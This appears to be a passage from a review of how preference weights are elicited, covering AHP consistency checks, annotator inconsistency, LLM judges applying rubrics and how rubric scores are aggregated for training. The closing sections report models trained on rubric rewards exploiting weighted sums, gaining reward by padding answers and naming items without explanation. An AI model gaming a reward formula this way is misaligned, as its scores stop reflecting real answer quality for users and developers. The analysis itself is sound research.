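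A redundant trade-off question also tests the size of the weights. The first reader's weights imply that one missing warning is as bad as 1.2 factual errors. If the reader then says that a missing warning is as bad as three errors, that answer conflicts with the weights. Finally, the analyst can compare two protocols, such as swing weighting and trade-offs. This can expose a bias that only one of them has, such as the effect of starting at 100 points, but not a bias they share.

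### The AHP consistency ratio

The analytic hierarchy process (AHP) uses more comparisons than it needs, so a person's answers can contradict each other. The consistency ratio measures how much they do. Suppose a reader says that errors are 3 times as important as warnings, warnings are 3 times as important as reading time, and errors are 5 times as important as reading time. The first two answers imply that the third should be 9.

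The calculation starts from $\lambda$, the largest eigenvalue of the comparison matrix, which exceeds the number of attributes when the answers conflict. For three attributes,

$$\lambda = 1 + d + \frac{1}{d}, \qquad d = \left(\frac{a_{12}\,a_{23}}{a_{13}}\right)^{1/3}$$

where $a_{12}$ is the stated ratio of the first attribute to the second, and so on. Here $d$ is the cube root of 9/5, or 1.216, so $\lambda$ is about 3.04. The consistency index (CI) and consistency ratio (CR) for $n$ attributes are

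$$\text{CI} = \frac{\lambda - n}{n-1}, \qquad \text{CR} = \frac{\text{CI}}{\text{RI}_n}$$

The random index, $\text{RI}_n$, is the average CI of matrices filled with random answers. Thomas Saaty put it at 0.58 for three attributes. The reader's CI is about 0.019, so the CR is about 0.03.

Now suppose the answers go in a circle, with errors 3 times as important as warnings, warnings 3 times as important as reading time, and reading time 3 times as important as errors. Then $d$ is 3, $\lambda$ is about 4.33 and the CR is about 1.15, slightly worse than the average for random answers.

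Analysts customarily accept a CR of up to 0.10. Critics call this cutoff arbitrary, and it gives some odd results with three attributes. A reader who favours errors over warnings, warnings over time, and errors over time, answering 3 each time, has given a clear order of importance but fails with a CR of 0.12. On the balanced scale, where the mildest preference has a ratio of 1.22, a reader could favour errors over warnings, warnings over time, and time over errors, each by that ratio, and pass with a CR of 0.03, using the same random index. The CR measures how far the numbers are from agreeing, which is a poor guide to whether the person has contradicted their own order of importance.

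### Removing contradictions automatically

Software can always calculate weights from contradictory answers, but the contradiction may not be visible in the weights. For the circle of threes, the principal eigenvector gives each attribute a weight of one third, the same weights a reader would get by saying that all three were equally important.

An algorithm could instead break the circle by reversing one answer, but it would then be setting the reader's values, because the attribute that comes first depends on which answer it reverses. Reversing the comparison of reading time with errors puts errors first, reversing errors with warnings puts warnings first, and reversing warnings with reading time puts reading time first.

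Linares (2009), in *Are inconsistent decisions better?*, tested automatic correction with 18 graduate students who compared five compact cars. An algorithm removed the inconsistencies from their comparisons and produced a new ranking. According to *Comparing inconsistency of Pairwise Comparison Matrices depending on entries*, which reviews several experiments on AHP, most of the students said the change did not represent their preferences better. Linares concluded that removing inconsistencies may not be worth the effort. The evidence is limited because the sample was small and the students judged the change only by their own impressions.

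A stronger reason to be careful is that the question itself can cause the contradiction. People using AHP usually compare importance without being given ranges, so they may imagine different ranges for different pairs. The next table shows how this could affect the first reader, whose values are perfectly consistent.

| Comparison | What the reader imagines | Values | More important |
|---|---|---|---|
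| Errors and warnings | One error, two missing warnings | 0.125 and 0.30 | Warnings |
| Warnings and time | One missing warning, five minutes | 0.15 and 0.20 | Time |
| Time and errors | Five minutes, four errors | 0.20 and 0.50 | Errors |

These answers form a cycle. If the reader gave the exact ratios, the CR would be 0.43, far above the cutoff. Reversing one of the answers would make the matrix more consistent, but solving the problem requires stating the ranges and asking again.

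### Does revision make a language model's weights more accurate?

Researchers need a standard to compare weights with before they can test whether removing contradictions improves them. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang and colleagues, October 2026) has one, although a language model rather than people compared the criteria. GPT-4.1 received a user's prompt and its rubric, then compared the criteria two at a time and chose which should carry more weight, or neither. It compared each pair in both orders, and a criterion counted as more important only if GPT-4.1 chose it both times.

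Yang and colleagues gave every win the same ratio and every other result a ratio of 1, then calculated the weights from the principal eigenvector. If the consistency ratio (CR) was above a threshold, they showed GPT-4.1 its earlier answers and reasons and had it judge every pair again. They replaced the old answers only if the new ones had a lower CR.

A second model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, marked which criteria each response met. Accuracy was the share of pairs in which the response with the higher weighted score was also labeled better in the benchmark, with half credit for ties. The benchmarks included scholarly questions (ResearchQA), problems with responses labeled by correctness (JudgeBench), and prompts with exact instructions (Precise-IF).

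| Benchmark | Equal weights | All pairs at once, with revision | Separate pairs, no revision | Separate pairs, with revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 0.771 | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.795 |
| ResearchQA | 0.583 | 0.592 | 0.607 | 0.612 |
| JudgeBench | 0.762 | 0.758 | 0.783 | 0.783 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 0.740 | 0.747 | 0.758 | 0.769 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 0.805 | 0.803 | 0.804 | 0.818 |
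| Precise-IF | 0.720 | 0.755 | 0.752 | 0.762 |

The full method beat equal weights on all six benchmarks, by an average of 2.6 percentage points. Asking about each pair separately mattered most. When GPT-4.1 judged all the pairs in a single query, accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 0.783 to 0.758, slightly below equal weights. When it assigned numerical weights directly, it beat equal weights by an average of only 0.2 points. These results support asking narrow questions rather than broad ones, at least for this model.

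Revising the comparisons helped less, adding less than one point on average. It added nothing on JudgeBench and 1.4 points on the hard chat questions, where the separate comparisons beat equal weights only after the model revised them.

Yang and colleagues chose the ratio for a win and the CR threshold separately for each benchmark. If they picked the settings that worked best on the same examples, the results are somewhat too favourable, and the small gains from revision are the most doubtful. The main result seems safer, because every ratio they tried from 2 upwards gave a higher average accuracy across four of the benchmarks than the best competing method.

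The CR doesn't suit this method well. The method gives every win the same ratio, so even a perfect order of importance counts as inconsistent. If the ratio is 2, errors count as twice as important as warnings and warnings as twice as important as time, but errors also count as only twice as important as time, when consistency would require four times. Yang and colleagues prove that the weights still come out in the right order. But the answers don't show how much more important one criterion is than another, so a decisive advantage and a slight one lead to the same weights.

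A low CR can also be meaningless. Suppose a model always favours whichever criterion comes first. It gives opposite answers when each pair is shown in the two orders, so every comparison becomes a tie. The CR is exactly 0, the best possible score, although the answers reflect only the order of presentation. GPT-4.1 is instructed not to invent a preference just to remove a conflict when revising, but the procedure still keeps whichever set of answers is more consistent.

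The questions also define importance without explicit ranges. They define it as how much credit a response should lose for failing a criterion, but a failure can mean one factual error or four, and revision would not reveal which meaning GPT-4.1's answers were based on.

Better weights appeared to help in training too. Before training, the small model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had a length-controlled win rate of 16.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with reference answers. Training raised it to 19.1% with equal weights and 23.5% with the new weights. However, GPT-4.1 both set the weights and judged the answers, so part of the gain may come from training the model to give answers that GPT-4.1 in particular rates highly.

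### Annotators who contradict themselves

Human annotators also contradict themselves, and Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some of their answers don't express preferences at all. They distinguish four types of response:

- a non-attitude, which comes from someone who has no opinion but answers anyway
- a constructed preference, which the person forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind
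- a measurement artefact, which results from a problem such as misreading the response or the task
- a genuine preference, which reflects the person's values or tastes, even if it is still unsettled.

The idea of non-attitudes comes from Philip Converse's 1964 work on public opinion. When people answered the same political questions months apart, many of their answers changed almost at random. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, improving the questions that produce constructed preferences, and fixing the causes of measurement artefacts.

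They looked for contradictions in two existing datasets. In the first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people talked to language models and rated the responses with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that participants could not see. In the second, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), Americans rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100.

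Ghafouri and colleagues compared pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 of 683 pairs inconsistent in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

They then examined 44 inconsistent cases in PRISM in which the prompt, response and model were identical. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other.

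PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so it compares seven pairs of similar ones. It treats the two prompts as equivalent in three pairs, but 16.7% of the annotators' paired scores for these differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. In the other four pairs, one prompt seemed clearly more harmful, but in 7.9% of the paired scores, the other prompt was rated more harmful by over 15 points.

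### Does inconsistency mean there is no preference?

These rates overstate the problem. In PluriHarms, 392 of the 673 pairs of scores were for prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues considered different, so a gap of 15 points could be correct. The rate falls from 36% to 11.6% if we count only large gaps between equivalent prompts and clear reversals between the others. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical responses.

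The 15-point threshold is also low. They chose it because it was about one standard deviation of the differences between a person's scores. If those differences are normally distributed around zero, 32% of them will exceed one standard deviation, so random error could produce inconsistencies at about the rates they found. Random error is much less likely to explain a jump from 100 to 0.

PRISM's design may also explain some of the 44 cases. After the first turn of each conversation, people rated two responses from the same model side by side. If the model produced the same text twice and someone adjusted only one slider, their ratings would look inconsistent even though they hadn't changed their mind. This is speculative, but four of the published examples include a score of exactly 50, where a slider left in the middle would be.

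The labels depend on judgment. Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar remarks as non-attitudes because they could not think of a plausible preference about them. They cite the close link between content and label as support for their categories, but they had used the content to choose the labels. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same scores. They also examined only inconsistent cases, so we can't infer from the 57% how common non-attitudes are in the whole dataset.

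Even a stable preference can produce different choices. With the noise assumed earlier, the first reader would choose answer A over answer B 79% of the time. If the analyst asked twice, the two choices would differ 33% of the time, compared with 50% for someone choosing at random. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating at least 15 to 20 items per annotator to estimate each person's consistency. With 20 repeated pairs as close as A and B, the first reader would change about seven answers and someone choosing at random would change about ten. Either number could easily vary by two, so the analyst often couldn't tell them apart. The test works much better for pairs in which one response is clearly superior.

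In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back two years later to talk to four models at once, then rate and rank them. The model a person rated highest was also the one they ranked first in 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% by chance. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two orders match and 0 on average when they are unrelated, was 0.57. This means a person's ratings and rankings put about 79% of the pairs of models in the same order.

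People named a different favourite in nearly a third of trials, even though they gave both answers about the same conversations in the same session. But their answers were far from random. On average, the ratings, the rankings and the prices people said they would pay put the four models in the same order. Discarding everyone who contradicted themselves would have lost a lot of information.

An analyst can't tell from overall scores alone why a rating changed. If the annotator who gave 87 and 54 had also rated the answer's balance and directness separately each time, the analyst could see whether those ratings had changed or only the importance the annotator gave each quality.

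### What filtering removes

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested what happens when developers keep only consistent annotators, and they measured consistency differently for this test. For each person, they calculated the variance of the harm ratings within a theme, such as privacy or harm to children. They then divided it by the variance they would expect in the same number of ratings drawn at random from all that person's ratings. A low ratio was supposed to indicate stable preferences.

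The half of annotators with lower ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. Removing the other half flipped the majority label (harmful or not harmful) for 18.6% of prompts.

But this measure compares a person's ratings of different prompts, so it can penalise people for noticing differences. Suppose five prompts about privacy range from an innocent question to a plan for stalking someone. One annotator scores them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, a variance of 800. Another scores them 90, 90, 95, 95 and 100, a variance of 14. If their ratings vary equally across the whole dataset, the second annotator looks much more consistent, even though the first distinguished between the prompts far better.

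This may also explain part of the 13.2-point gap. Someone who considers almost everything in a theme very harmful gives scores near 100, so their scores have little room to vary. Their ratio would then be low because they are strict, whether or not they would give the same scores again.

In the simulations behind the filtering result, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew panels of five people. Majority labels changed for 17 prompts when the panels came from the more consistent half of annotators and for 11 when they came from the less consistent half. Since labels changed with both halves, some of the effect may come simply from using a different group of people. Comparing these results with those from random halves would show how much.

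A changed label isn't necessarily a better one, and Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering improves reward models. If the annotators the filter removes are simply more permissive, it would make the data stricter by excluding people with a different view of harm.

### Consistent answers can still be wrong

A weight can pass every consistency check and still be inaccurate. If a reader keeps the old weights when the range of reading times shrinks, those weights value an avoided error at 38 seconds instead of about three minutes. The same reader may still give the same weights next month, rank the attributes in the same order and give AHP ratios with a CR of exactly 0.

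The experiment on nuclear waste sites in *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* shows that consistent weights can be inaccurate. Borcherding and colleagues checked consistency by comparing people's rankings with their numbers within the same method. Importance ratios and swing weighting did better on this check than trade-offs, but their weights were so far from the managers' that the researchers doubted whether the two methods were useful.

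Swing weighting may produce more consistent answers partly because people can look at their ranking and choose points to match it. In a trade-off question, they give a number of minutes or dollars and the analyst calculates the weight afterwards, so they can't easily make the weight agree with an earlier ranking. A contradiction in trade-off answers may therefore reveal uncertainty that swing weighting hides.

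### Letting people revise their answers

An analyst can show contradictions to the person instead of correcting them automatically. Pöyhönen recommends using extra questions to look for biases throughout the weighting, and asking the person to explain any inconsistencies. For example, the analyst can divide an attribute into parts and see whether its total weight changes. The person's explanation may reveal that they imagined a different range, misunderstood the question or really are undecided.

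There is little evidence that consistency checks make the final weights more accurate. Pöyhönen writes that nobody yet knew whether an analyst's help was enough to prevent biases. *Comparing inconsistency of Pairwise Comparison Matrices depending on entries* describes an experiment in which 80% of participants changed their initial ranking, mostly in agreement with the ranking from a multi-attribute model. In another experiment it describes, people ranked the options at the start, after making AHP comparisons, and after seeing AHP's ranking, and the rankings were similar.

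Neither result shows whether the checks improve the weights. People may move towards a model's ranking because they noticed a mistake or because they trust the model, and they may keep their own ranking because they have a firm preference or because they don't want to admit a mistake. A better test would be whether the revised weights predict later choices more accurately than the original ones.

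How the analyst presents an earlier answer probably matters too. Kirk and colleagues showed the returning participants the statements they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave. 92% agreed that their statement still reflected their preferences, but 46.8% chose to edit it, mostly in small ways. Asking people to write a new statement before showing them the old one would have tested stability better, because it is easy to agree with something you wrote yourself.

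Sometimes a person doesn't need to resolve the contradiction. In preference programming, people give an interval for each judgment instead of a single number. They narrow the intervals until one option is better than another under every set of weights the intervals still allow. When Pöyhönen tested this with groups, it helped them have a structured discussion, but she did not test whether the resulting weights were accurate.

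For example, the first reader's swing weights made errors 2.5 times as important as reading time, but the reader's answer of 4 minutes to the trade-off question made them only 1.6 times as important. Answer A beats answer B whenever the ratio is above 1.2, so the reader can choose A without deciding which figure is right. An analyst who wants to record the trade-off itself can report that avoiding an error is worth between about 2 and 3.1 minutes of reading.

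## What changes when feedback on language models is collected criterion by criterion?

Developers who train language models usually ask people which response is better, or have a judge model check a list of criteria. They rarely ask anyone for weights, so anyone who wants to know the trade-offs has to infer them from the answers. Some ways of collecting feedback make this much easier than others.

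### Three designs

In the simplest design, annotators make one overall choice. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset, they compared two responses and scored how strongly they preferred one. The published preference is the average of the three scores that agree most, rounded to a whole number. Scores of +1, +1 and −1 average 0.33, which rounds to 0, a tie, even though no annotator rated the responses equal. An overall preference also doesn't record the trade-offs behind it.

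A second design asks about separate criteria and for an overall choice. MultiPref, which *ResponseRank* (2025) uses to train reward models, has 10,461 pairs of responses. Two experts and two crowdworkers compared each pair on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and said which response they preferred overall. If someone finds A more truthful and B more helpful but prefers A, the answers record a trade-off. HelpSteer2 is a partial version of this design. According to *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), its annotators rated helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, so researchers who need an overall preference have to substitute one of these ratings, usually helpfulness.

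In the third design, which the rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues use, a formula combines the criteria and nobody makes an overall choice. The developer's weights set the trade-offs, although Fan and colleagues showed that a judge model's uneven scores can change how much each criterion counts.

Asking about each criterion separately doesn't always reveal trade-offs. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers picked the more helpful response in some conversations and the more harmful one in others. Because the two questions came up in different conversations, the data don't show how much helpfulness anyone would give up for safety.

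### Why criterion scores can leave the winner open

Even perfect scores on every criterion don't show whether answer A or answer B to the ibuprofen question is better. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, describe such cases with a set $W$ of all the weights that a rubric allows, much as in preference programming. If $x_i$ is A's lead over B on criterion $i$, A's overall lead lies somewhere in the interval

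$$\left[\ \min_{w \in W} \sum_i w_i x_i \ ,\ \ \max_{w \in W} \sum_i w_i x_i \ \right]$$

A wins if the whole interval is above zero and B wins if it is all below. Otherwise the rubric leaves the winner open.

For the ibuprofen answers, A's lead is $0.5\,w_{\text{errors}} - 0.6\,w_{\text{time}}$. If a developer has decided only that every weight is at least 0.1 and that errors matter at least as much as reading time, the lead could be anywhere from −0.045 to 0.34, so either answer could win. If the developer adds that errors matter at least 1.5 times as much as time, the lead is between 0.015 and 0.34, so A wins even though the exact weights are still unknown.

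A developer who has decided only that all the weights are positive can rank one response above another only by dominance, meaning that it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. Pan and colleagues call this the strict Pareto rule. When each response is better on some criterion, a judge has to add an assumption to name a winner. Pan and colleagues call doing this without stating the assumption "silent value completion".

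### AI judges that name a winner anyway

To measure how often this happens, Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench, a set of 4,200 pairs of answers to simple problems, such as which of 66 and 11 is larger. The five criteria are correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word. Software can check all five, so the scores are not in doubt. One answer dominates in 2,566 pairs, the two are equal in 289, and the criteria conflict in 1,345.

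In the main test, the judges were six open-weight models with no reasoning step. They saw only a list of which answer each criterion favoured, not the answers themselves. They were told to apply the dominance rule and not to use weights, priorities or majority votes. All six handled every dominant and equal pair correctly, but they also named a winner in some of the conflicts, from 9% for Mistral-Small-24B to 81% for GLM-4-9B.

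Much of this looks like position bias rather than a view about which criteria matter. When Pan and colleagues swapped the labels of the two answers, GLM-4-9B chose the answer labelled A both times in 766 of the 1,345 conflicts. It chose the same answer whichever label it had in only 176, and Mistral never did. Across the six models, 577 choices stayed the same after the swap, and all of them went to the answer that won on more criteria. Choosing by the number of criteria won weights them equally, so being correct counts no more than including a required word.

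Reasoning almost eliminated these errors. Pan and colleagues tested three models with reasoning switched on, using every possible pattern of wins, losses and ties on five criteria. The models named an unsupported winner in only 2 of 9,720 judgments where the criteria conflicted. In one, the model overlooked a criterion. In the other, it acknowledged a four-to-one conflict but still named the winner on four criteria as the overall winner.

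However, reasoning can't supply a trade-off that the instructions leave out. GPT-6.1-sol, a stronger reasoning model, was given the full answers for 200 of the conflicts, each in both orders, for a total of 400 judgments. Under the dominance rule, it never named a winner. When the instructions did not mention trade-offs, it named a winner in 176 judgments, although it could have called the result undetermined. It named one in 5% of conflicts where one criterion favored each answer, and in 96% of those where four criteria favored one answer and one favored the other. Whenever it named a winner and one answer had won on more criteria, it chose that answer. In 119 of the 400 judgments (29.8%), it named a winner without giving a reason why that answer's advantages outweighed its disadvantages.

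The prompt allowed an explanation but did not require one, so part of the 29.8% may reflect short answers. GPT-6.1-sol stated its assumptions more often when it judged real responses from MultiPref. It named a winner in 36 cases where it had reported a conflict, and it gave its reason for the trade-off in 29 of them.

The problem was different with real responses. In 23 MultiPref pairs, the criteria conflicted and all four human raters agreed on which response was better on each criterion. Four reasoning models judged these pairs under the dominance rule, and they still named winners in 36% to 86% of their valid answers. They had followed the rule correctly, but their own scores did not contain the conflict that all four people had seen, so better instructions for combining scores would not fix the problem.

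Raters can agree on the criterion scores and still disagree about the winner. They made opposite overall choices in seven of the same 23 pairs, and in four of those seven, people on opposite sides had given identical scores on every criterion. Like the two readers of the ibuprofen answers, these people seem to differ only in their trade-offs.

### A rater's own scores and other people's

Pan and colleagues next removed the AI judge and applied the dominance rule directly to people's scores in MultiPref. They looked at 2,707 overall choices for which the rule produced a winner both from the rater's own scores and from the average of the other three raters' scores. The winner contradicted the rater's overall choice in 16 cases (0.6%) when the rule used the rater's own scores, and in 780 (28.8%) when it used the other raters' average.

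Averaging did not cause this. In a second comparison, on 2,175 choices, the scores of one randomly assigned peer mispredicted the choice 29.9% of the time, and the average of three peers did so 27.1% of the time. Averaging, which should cancel random slips, barely improved predictions of a fourth person's choices. A reward model trained on average ratings may describe the group well and still be wrong about a particular user in more than a quarter of clear cases.

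Averaging scores across raters can also hide conflicts between criteria. Suppose three raters compare A with B, with positive scores favouring A. They give +1, +0.5 and 0 for helpfulness and −0.5, +0.5 and +0.5 for truthfulness. The averages are 0.5 and 0.17, so A seems to dominate, although the first rater had to choose between a more helpful response and a more truthful one. In MultiPref, one response dominated in 80% of cases with averaged scores but only 70% with the rater's own. Most of the additional cases were pairs that the rater had called a tie overall. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators in HelpSteer2 disagreed about which response was better in 24% of examples, even after leaving out cases with only slight preferences.

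The 0.6% rate is so low that raters' criterion scores and overall choices were probably not independent. A low rate is partly expected, because a rater could contradict the dominance rule only by choosing a response they had rated no better on any criterion. But a halo effect would also produce a low rate. In that case, the criterion scores would partly repeat the overall choice, and the 28.8% would mostly measure how often people disagree about which response is better overall.

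Changing the order of the questions doesn't remove this problem. In *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (2025), raters compared reports on each criterion before making an overall choice, and *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) used the same order for coding answers. But a rater has usually read both responses before the first question and may already have a favourite. The criterion answers can also influence the overall choice. A cleaner test would have one group score the criteria and another group choose, as Arkes and colleagues did with presentations.

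MultiPref also contains few trade-offs to study. Pan and colleagues' sample has 3,515 definite overall choices. Applying the dominance rule to the rater's own scores gave a winner in 3,269 of them, so at most 246 choices, or 7%, could have required a trade-off.

### What people traded in HUMAINE

For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) collected a larger dataset, HUMAINE, from 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. Each person chose a topic, talked to two anonymous models at once, then compared them on task performance, on communication style, on how smoothly the conversation went, and on trust, ethics and safety. They also chose an overall winner. The criterion scores showed differences that the overall result did not. For example, Grok 3 ranked second of 28 models on task performance but eighth on communication style.

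People called the models equal on trust, ethics and safety 65% of the time, compared with 10% when choosing an overall winner. The models may behave equally safely in conversations on topics people choose for themselves, so the frequent ties don't show that people care little about safety.

Pan and colleagues used 30,425 of the comparisons to test what happens when a developer states a partial trade-off. The dominance rule gave a winner in 78.0% of them and contradicted 0.9% of people's definite overall choices. The researchers then assumed that each of the four criteria has a weight between 0.20 and 0.40. Whatever the exact weights are, a model that wins on three criteria and loses on the fourth then wins overall by at least 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. This settled another 756 comparisons, but 3.9% of those verdicts contradicted a definite choice.

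A second version allowed a weight on safety of up to 0.55. A model that won on everything except safety could then have a lead of 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10, so the rule left those cases undecided. In the published counts for the two versions, when one model was better only on safety and the other on everything else, people with a definite preference chose the safer model in 14 of 225 cases (6.2%). When the single criterion was one of the other three, they chose the model that was better on it in 14 of 498 cases (2.8%). This suggests that safety had somewhat more weight than the other criteria, though the numbers are small and the data don't record how large each difference was.

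### Learning a rater's weights from a few choices

A developer can infer limits on a rater's weights from the rater's choices instead of assuming them. Pan and colleagues tried this with 80 MultiPref raters. For each rater, they took the earliest pairs in which the rater's criterion scores conflicted and kept only the weights that fitted the rater's overall choices. They then used those weights to predict the rater's later choices.

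| Most comparisons per rater | Comparisons used in total | Raters whose choices fitted no weights | Extra winners named | Wrong, where the rater had a definite preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 0 | 62 | 5 of 61 (8%) |
| 2 | 117 | 1 | 92 | 12 of 89 (13%) |
| 4 | 180 | 2 | 110 | 16 of 106 (15%) |
| 8 | 225 | 4 | 98 | 16 of 95 (17%) |

With up to four comparisons per rater, the method picked a winner in 110 cases that the dominance rule had left undecided, which is only 2.3% of the 4,847 later judgments. Where the rater had a definite preference, the method was wrong 15% of the time. Guessing would be wrong about half the time, so the inferred weights contained some information. The dominance rule was wrong in only 0.7% of cases, but it decides only the easy ones. A fairer comparison would be with another way of settling the same conflicts, such as equal weights.

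Using more choices did not improve the predictions, probably because the method treats every choice as certain. With the noise assumed earlier, the first reader picks A over B 79% of the time. If four choices were each this close, all four would match the reader's weights only 39% of the time, and a single mismatch rules out the true weights. When a rater's choices contradicted each other, Pan and colleagues returned to the dominance rule, which explains why the number of extra winners fell from 110 to 98. A model that allows for noise, such as Bradley–Terry, would lead to more cautious conclusions from the same choices.

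The method also ran out of suitable pairs. Each of the 80 raters had already compared at least 50 pairs and could supply up to eight in which the criteria conflicted, but the total came to only 225. A developer who wants to learn people's trade-offs would have to deliberately choose pairs with conflicting criteria.

### Separate ratings or overall choices as training data

Few experiments from 2025 and 2026 compare people's attribute ratings directly with their overall choices as training data for language models. In an older study, *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 69.0% of the time about which response was more helpful and 66.5% about which was safer, but only 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. This fits the evidence from decision analysis, with the same caveat that separate ratings leave out how people's trade-offs differ. The developer then sets the balance during training.

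*PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) collected separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, as well as a single preference, for the same question-and-answer pairs. Models trained on the separate labels did better on both criteria than models trained on the single preference. But the training methods differed too, so the separate labels may not account for all of the improvement.

The closest recent experiments combine people's choices with statements about their preferences. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, had 450 people choose between actions in moral dilemmas and 449 people choose between films. A language model had first identified ten dimensions for each topic, such as how private an action is or how emotional a film is. After each choice, participants could read and correct plain statements of what the system had inferred about their preferences. The system then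 fitted weights to the choices while keeping them close to the corrected statements. Including the corrections made its predictions of other choices more accurate.

This is good evidence that attribute answers add something to overall choices, because the test consisted of overall choices. It doesn't show that attribute answers are better on their own. The participants were also correcting a suggestion, which may have anchored them, and they gave more information than people who only made choices.

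*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compares two ways of asking for overall judgments. Fifteen expert annotators first rated the aesthetic quality of images one at a time and then compared the same images in pairs. The ratings took about 7 hours in total and the comparisons about 108. This gives an idea of how long paired comparisons can take, but the study didn't test separate criteria.

### One criterion at a time or the whole checklist

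When a judge model applies a rubric, the developer can send it one criterion at a time or the whole list at once. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, mainly sent criteria separately because this might prevent a halo effect. They compared low-cost language models with specialised classifiers on 5,003 criterion judgments that people had also made. Their main conclusions were the same whether they sent the criteria separately or together, so sending the whole list does not seem to do much harm as long as the judge still gives a verdict on each criterion.

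A larger problem was that the judges shared their errors. On every set of graded criteria, they agreed with each other more than with people. For the HelpSteer2 responses, agreement was 0.66 between judges but only 0.31 between judges and human labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Averaging several such judges would leave most of the error, as averaging ratings with a strong halo does.

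Separate verdicts make a judge's weaknesses easier to find. One judge model tested in *Autorubric* (2026) had a recall of 0.70 for brevity but 0.14 for verbosity, so it missed most of the wordy responses, a weakness that a single overall score would have hidden.

It matters more whether the judge gives a separate verdict on each criterion, which a formula then adds up, or reads the checklist and returns one score. Gunjal and colleagues call the first method explicit aggregation and the second implicit aggregation. *KMed-31B Technical Report* compares the two after 200 steps of training.

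| Measure | Separate verdicts, added up | One score for the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Positive criteria met during training | 89.6% | 72.9% |
| HealthBench Hard | 56.2 | 50.5 |
| HealthBench Hard, corrected for length | 3.8 | 31.9 |
| HealthBench Professional | 68.3 | 64.1 |
| HealthBench Professional, corrected for length | 44.6 | 53.5 |

Separate verdicts on each criterion produced higher scores than a single overall score, but the answers were about twice as long. The report suggests that a judge giving one score stops rewarding extra content once it no longer changes the judge's overall view, while a sum rewards every criterion met. Which method looks better depends on how heavily length is penalized. At the correction rate of 3.92 points per 500 characters, the HealthBench Hard scores imply average answers of about 8,700 characters with separate verdicts and 4,400 with a single score.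 The two methods would tie at a rate of about 0.66 points, so adding up separate verdicts is better only for someone who would deduct less than that for 500 extra characters.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar advantage for a single score. With the same medical criteria, the model trained on one score for the whole list reached 36.7 on the held-out physicians' criteria, while the model trained on a weighted sum reached 26.0. The single score helped much less in science, where the criteria required real derivations.

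A single score also hides the trade-offs again, this time inside the judge model. In medicine this may have been better than a crude sum, but a developer can't assume the judge weighs criteria sensibly. In TradeoffBench, GPT-6.1-sol mostly chose whichever answer won on more criteria.

*From Structure to Validity* (2026) seems to contradict these results. It kept the criteria and verdicts fixed, and neither new weights nor a tree structure consistently improved the scores. The results may differ because it evaluated existing responses. Good responses often do well on most criteria, so the formula for combining the verdicts makes little difference. Training can lead a model to produce responses that exploit the formula, and the choice of formula matters most for those responses.

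### Stopping easy criteria from making up for an essential one

With a weighted sum, an answer that misses an essential criterion can make up the lost points on easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured this compensation by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recording how the reward changed.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups | Rewritten groups with failure clauses |
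|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without explaining it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Rewording an answer without changing its meaning changed the rewards by about one point, so the smallest changes in the table may be noise. Under the weighted sum, naming an item raised the reward far more than deleting the key advice lowered it. Grouping the same criteria, and giving credit only when an answer met every criterion in a group, removed that gain. A failure clause cancels the group's credit if the answer meets a stated condition, such as delaying urgent care, whatever else it contains.

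The groups and failure clauses together raised the trained model's score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8. Without the clauses, the score was 34.5, but the difference could be due to variation between training runs. Allowing partial credit within a group gave 36.3, so the all-or-nothing rule was not essential. The group scores are still added together, and the trained model still wrote answers of about 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training.

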